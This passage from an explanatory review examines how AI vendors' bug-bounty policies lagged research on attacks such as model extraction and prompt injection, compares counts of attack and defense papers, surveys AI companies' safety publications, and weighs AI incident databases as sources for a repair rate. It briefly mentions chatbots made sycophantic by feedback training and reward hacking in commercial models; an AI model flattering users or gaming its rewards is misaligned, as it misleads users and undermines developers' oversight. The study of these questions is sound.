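Piao and colleagues also used archived web pages to date changes to these policies. The earliest mention of AI came in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded attacks on its AI systems from its policy. By then, researchers had been asking for 12 years whether machine learning could be secure, and public reports of AI incidents went back to 2012.

Model extraction shows the clearest lag between published research and disclosure policy. Researchers published the first such attack in 2016, and Google and Microsoft became the first vendors to accept reports of it in 2023, about seven years later. This lag does not measure the time to a deployed fix.

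The lag seems to have been much shorter for prompt injection, but the evidence is doubtful. According to Piao and colleagues, the software company Asana began accepting reports of prompt injection in 2020, a year after academics had studied a related attack. However, they date Asana's change to March in one place and June in another, and the term "prompt injection" came into general use only in 2022.

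Most vendors reacted after ChatGPT appeared. In the study, 70% of the mentions of AI in the policies date from 2023 and 2024, compared with 45% of the incidents and 46% of the academic papers. The lag may be smaller than it looks, because a vendor could have accepted AI flaws earlier under general wording. The data end in August 2025, when vendors were still changing their policies.

The policies have a larger gap in their coverage of harms that reach the public. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents involving these vendors, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such content. Most vendors would probably not accept reports of sycophancy either, because flattering a user does not breach security.

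### Counts of attack and defense papers

If researchers publish more attacks than defenses, companies might lack fixes because nobody has invented them. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, checked for this imbalance by sorting the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy. Zhang found 644 different attack papers and 518 defense papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1.

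The ratio of attack papers to defense papers depends heavily on which reviews are in the sample. One review of attacks on image classifiers and similar models cited 172 attack papers and five defense papers, while a review of certified robustness cited 19 attack papers and 162 defense papers. The overall ratio is 1.40, counting a paper once for each review that cites it. Leaving out only the first review lowers the ratio to 1.10, and leaving out only the second raises it to 1.92.

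Zhang also examined 21 other surveys and could calculate the ratio of attack papers to defense papers for 15 of them. The average ratio was 2.15, but averaging ratios exaggerates an imbalance. If one survey cites twice as many attacks as defenses and another cites half as many, the average ratio is 1.25, although the two kinds of paper may be equally common overall. Adding up the papers in all 15 surveys gives 627 attack papers and 374 defense papers, a ratio of 1.68.

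Attack papers therefore seem to be more common, but not by enough to explain why so many failures remain unfixed. The counts include only papers that reviewers chose to cite, and a review organized around one type of attack will cite more attack papers.

### Whether more defense papers would mean more fixes

Zhang argues that the academic system rewards attacks. An attacker can publish after breaking one version of one model, while the designer of a defense has to show that it works on many models and against attackers who adapt, without making the models much worse. Another researcher may break the defense a few months later. Differences between conferences offer some support for this view. In the sample, attack papers outnumbered defense papers by 2.1 to 1 at security conferences, but by only 1.12 to 1 at AI conferences. Defense is equally hard wherever the work appears, so the customs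 of a field probably matter too, although the conferences also attract different topics.

The difficulty of defense is still the better explanation for most of the missing fixes. The literature on certified robustness is among the richest in defenses, yet it has done little for chatbots. Conversely, surveys of model stealing cite more attacks than defenses, but OpenAI and Google could block Carlini and colleagues' attack with a simple change to their interfaces. Dozens of papers proposed ineffective defenses against adversarial examples, and more such papers would not have made image classifiers safer.

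Zhang also acknowledges that good ideas may already exist but that companies find them expensive or awkward to use. Adversarial training fits this description because it reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. Companies may also use defenses without describing them publicly. Counting papers therefore cannot show whether a defense has yet to be invented, is too expensive to use, or is being kept secret.

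More and better defense research would still help where it produces something companies can deploy. For example, Anthropic's constitutional classifiers went from a research prototype to a product in under four months. Paper counts measure some of the effort put into defenses, but they belong in neither the numerator nor the denominator of a repair rate.

### What AI companies publish about safety

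Counts of companies' own papers have a similar weakness. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about improving the use of human feedback in training, 19 about understanding a model's internal workings, and 10 about robustness to unusual inputs. One studied examples of bad behavior that researchers had created on purpose, and none studied how to limit the harm from a model with aims its developer did not intend.

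The review by Delaney and colleagues ends before Anthropic published its classifiers and before most of the work on reward hacking in commercial models. It also excludes research on correcting systems already in use, which is the most relevant to repairs. Its largest category, research on training with human feedback, shows why a safety paper does not count as a fix. Such training makes chatbots less offensive, but it can also make them more sycophantic.

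Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked more directly at deployment. They collected 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities, from January 2020 to March 2025. Company research increasingly concentrated on training and testing models before release. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation or persuasion.

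Strauss and colleagues suspect that companies avoid research that could embarrass their products. Outsiders have more freedom to publish but cannot see how people use those products. The 4% may be somewhat too low, because it comes from a keyword search of titles and abstracts and excludes system cards. Neither study can show how often companies fix deployed products, because a company could make many fixes without writing a paper.

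### Why incident databases do not give a repair rate

Incident databases record failures that affected people outside the laboratory, so they seem like a natural source for estimating how often failures are fixed. Two studies of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about AI failures, gave very different answers.

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, found some reported response in 1,136 of the database's 1,200 entries, or 95%. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied an earlier version of the database with 962 incidents and found only five reports in which a developer or user of the system had responded officially and on its own initiative.

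The two teams counted different things. Popchanovska and colleagues had a language model read one news article per entry and list every action that anyone took afterward, including lawsuits, investigations, apologies and promises. Richards and colleagues examined the 163 reports, covering 48 incidents, that the database's editors had tagged as official responses. Of these reports, 97% did not meet the editors' own definition. Many described the reactions of victims, parents or lawmakers, or quoted a spokesperson who was answering a journalist. The editors also began tagging only in 2023.

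Neither count shows whether anyone repaired the system. The five official responses included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release, and Google's statement about historically inaccurate pictures from Gemini. Richards and colleagues observed that the companies promised to improve but said almost nothing about what they would change.

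Popchanovska and colleagues also covered two other databases, for a total of 9,705 entries. The language model found no response in 29% of them, but the share was 5% in the AI Incident Database, 18% in the AIAAIC Repository and 35% in the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. These differences probably come more from how the databases are compiled than from how companies respond. The databases collect different kinds of articles, including some that do not describe an AI incident, and the same incident can appear in more than one database.

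News outlets are also more likely to report some kinds of response than others. Among the entries with a response, between 34% and 45% included action by a court, the police or a regulator, depending on the database, and between 20% and 25% included a restriction, such as switching off a feature. Lawsuits are public and newsworthy, and Popchanovska and colleagues warn that their figures probably understate internal repairs.

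Sometimes the response to a failure deals only with the people involved. Five of the entries concern lawyers in New York, Utah and California who filed documents citing court cases that AI tools had invented. Judges fined the lawyers or ordered them to pay costs, and one firm dismissed a clerk. None of the articles mentioned a change to the tools.

Because the researchers used only one article per entry, they could also miss later developments. The technology site CNET told its staff one January that it would stop using AI to write articles, after readers found errors in them. By February, it was reportedly preparing to start again. The choice of a January or February article would have determined whether the researchers recorded a withdrawal or something closer to a pause.

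To calculate a repair rate, the editors of AI incident databases would need to record which version of a system failed, what its maker changed and when, and whether the failure recurred when someone tested for it again. Air accident investigators, whose work inspired the AI Incident Database, can demand this information, but the editors depend on journalists, who seldom retest a chatbot after the story has run.
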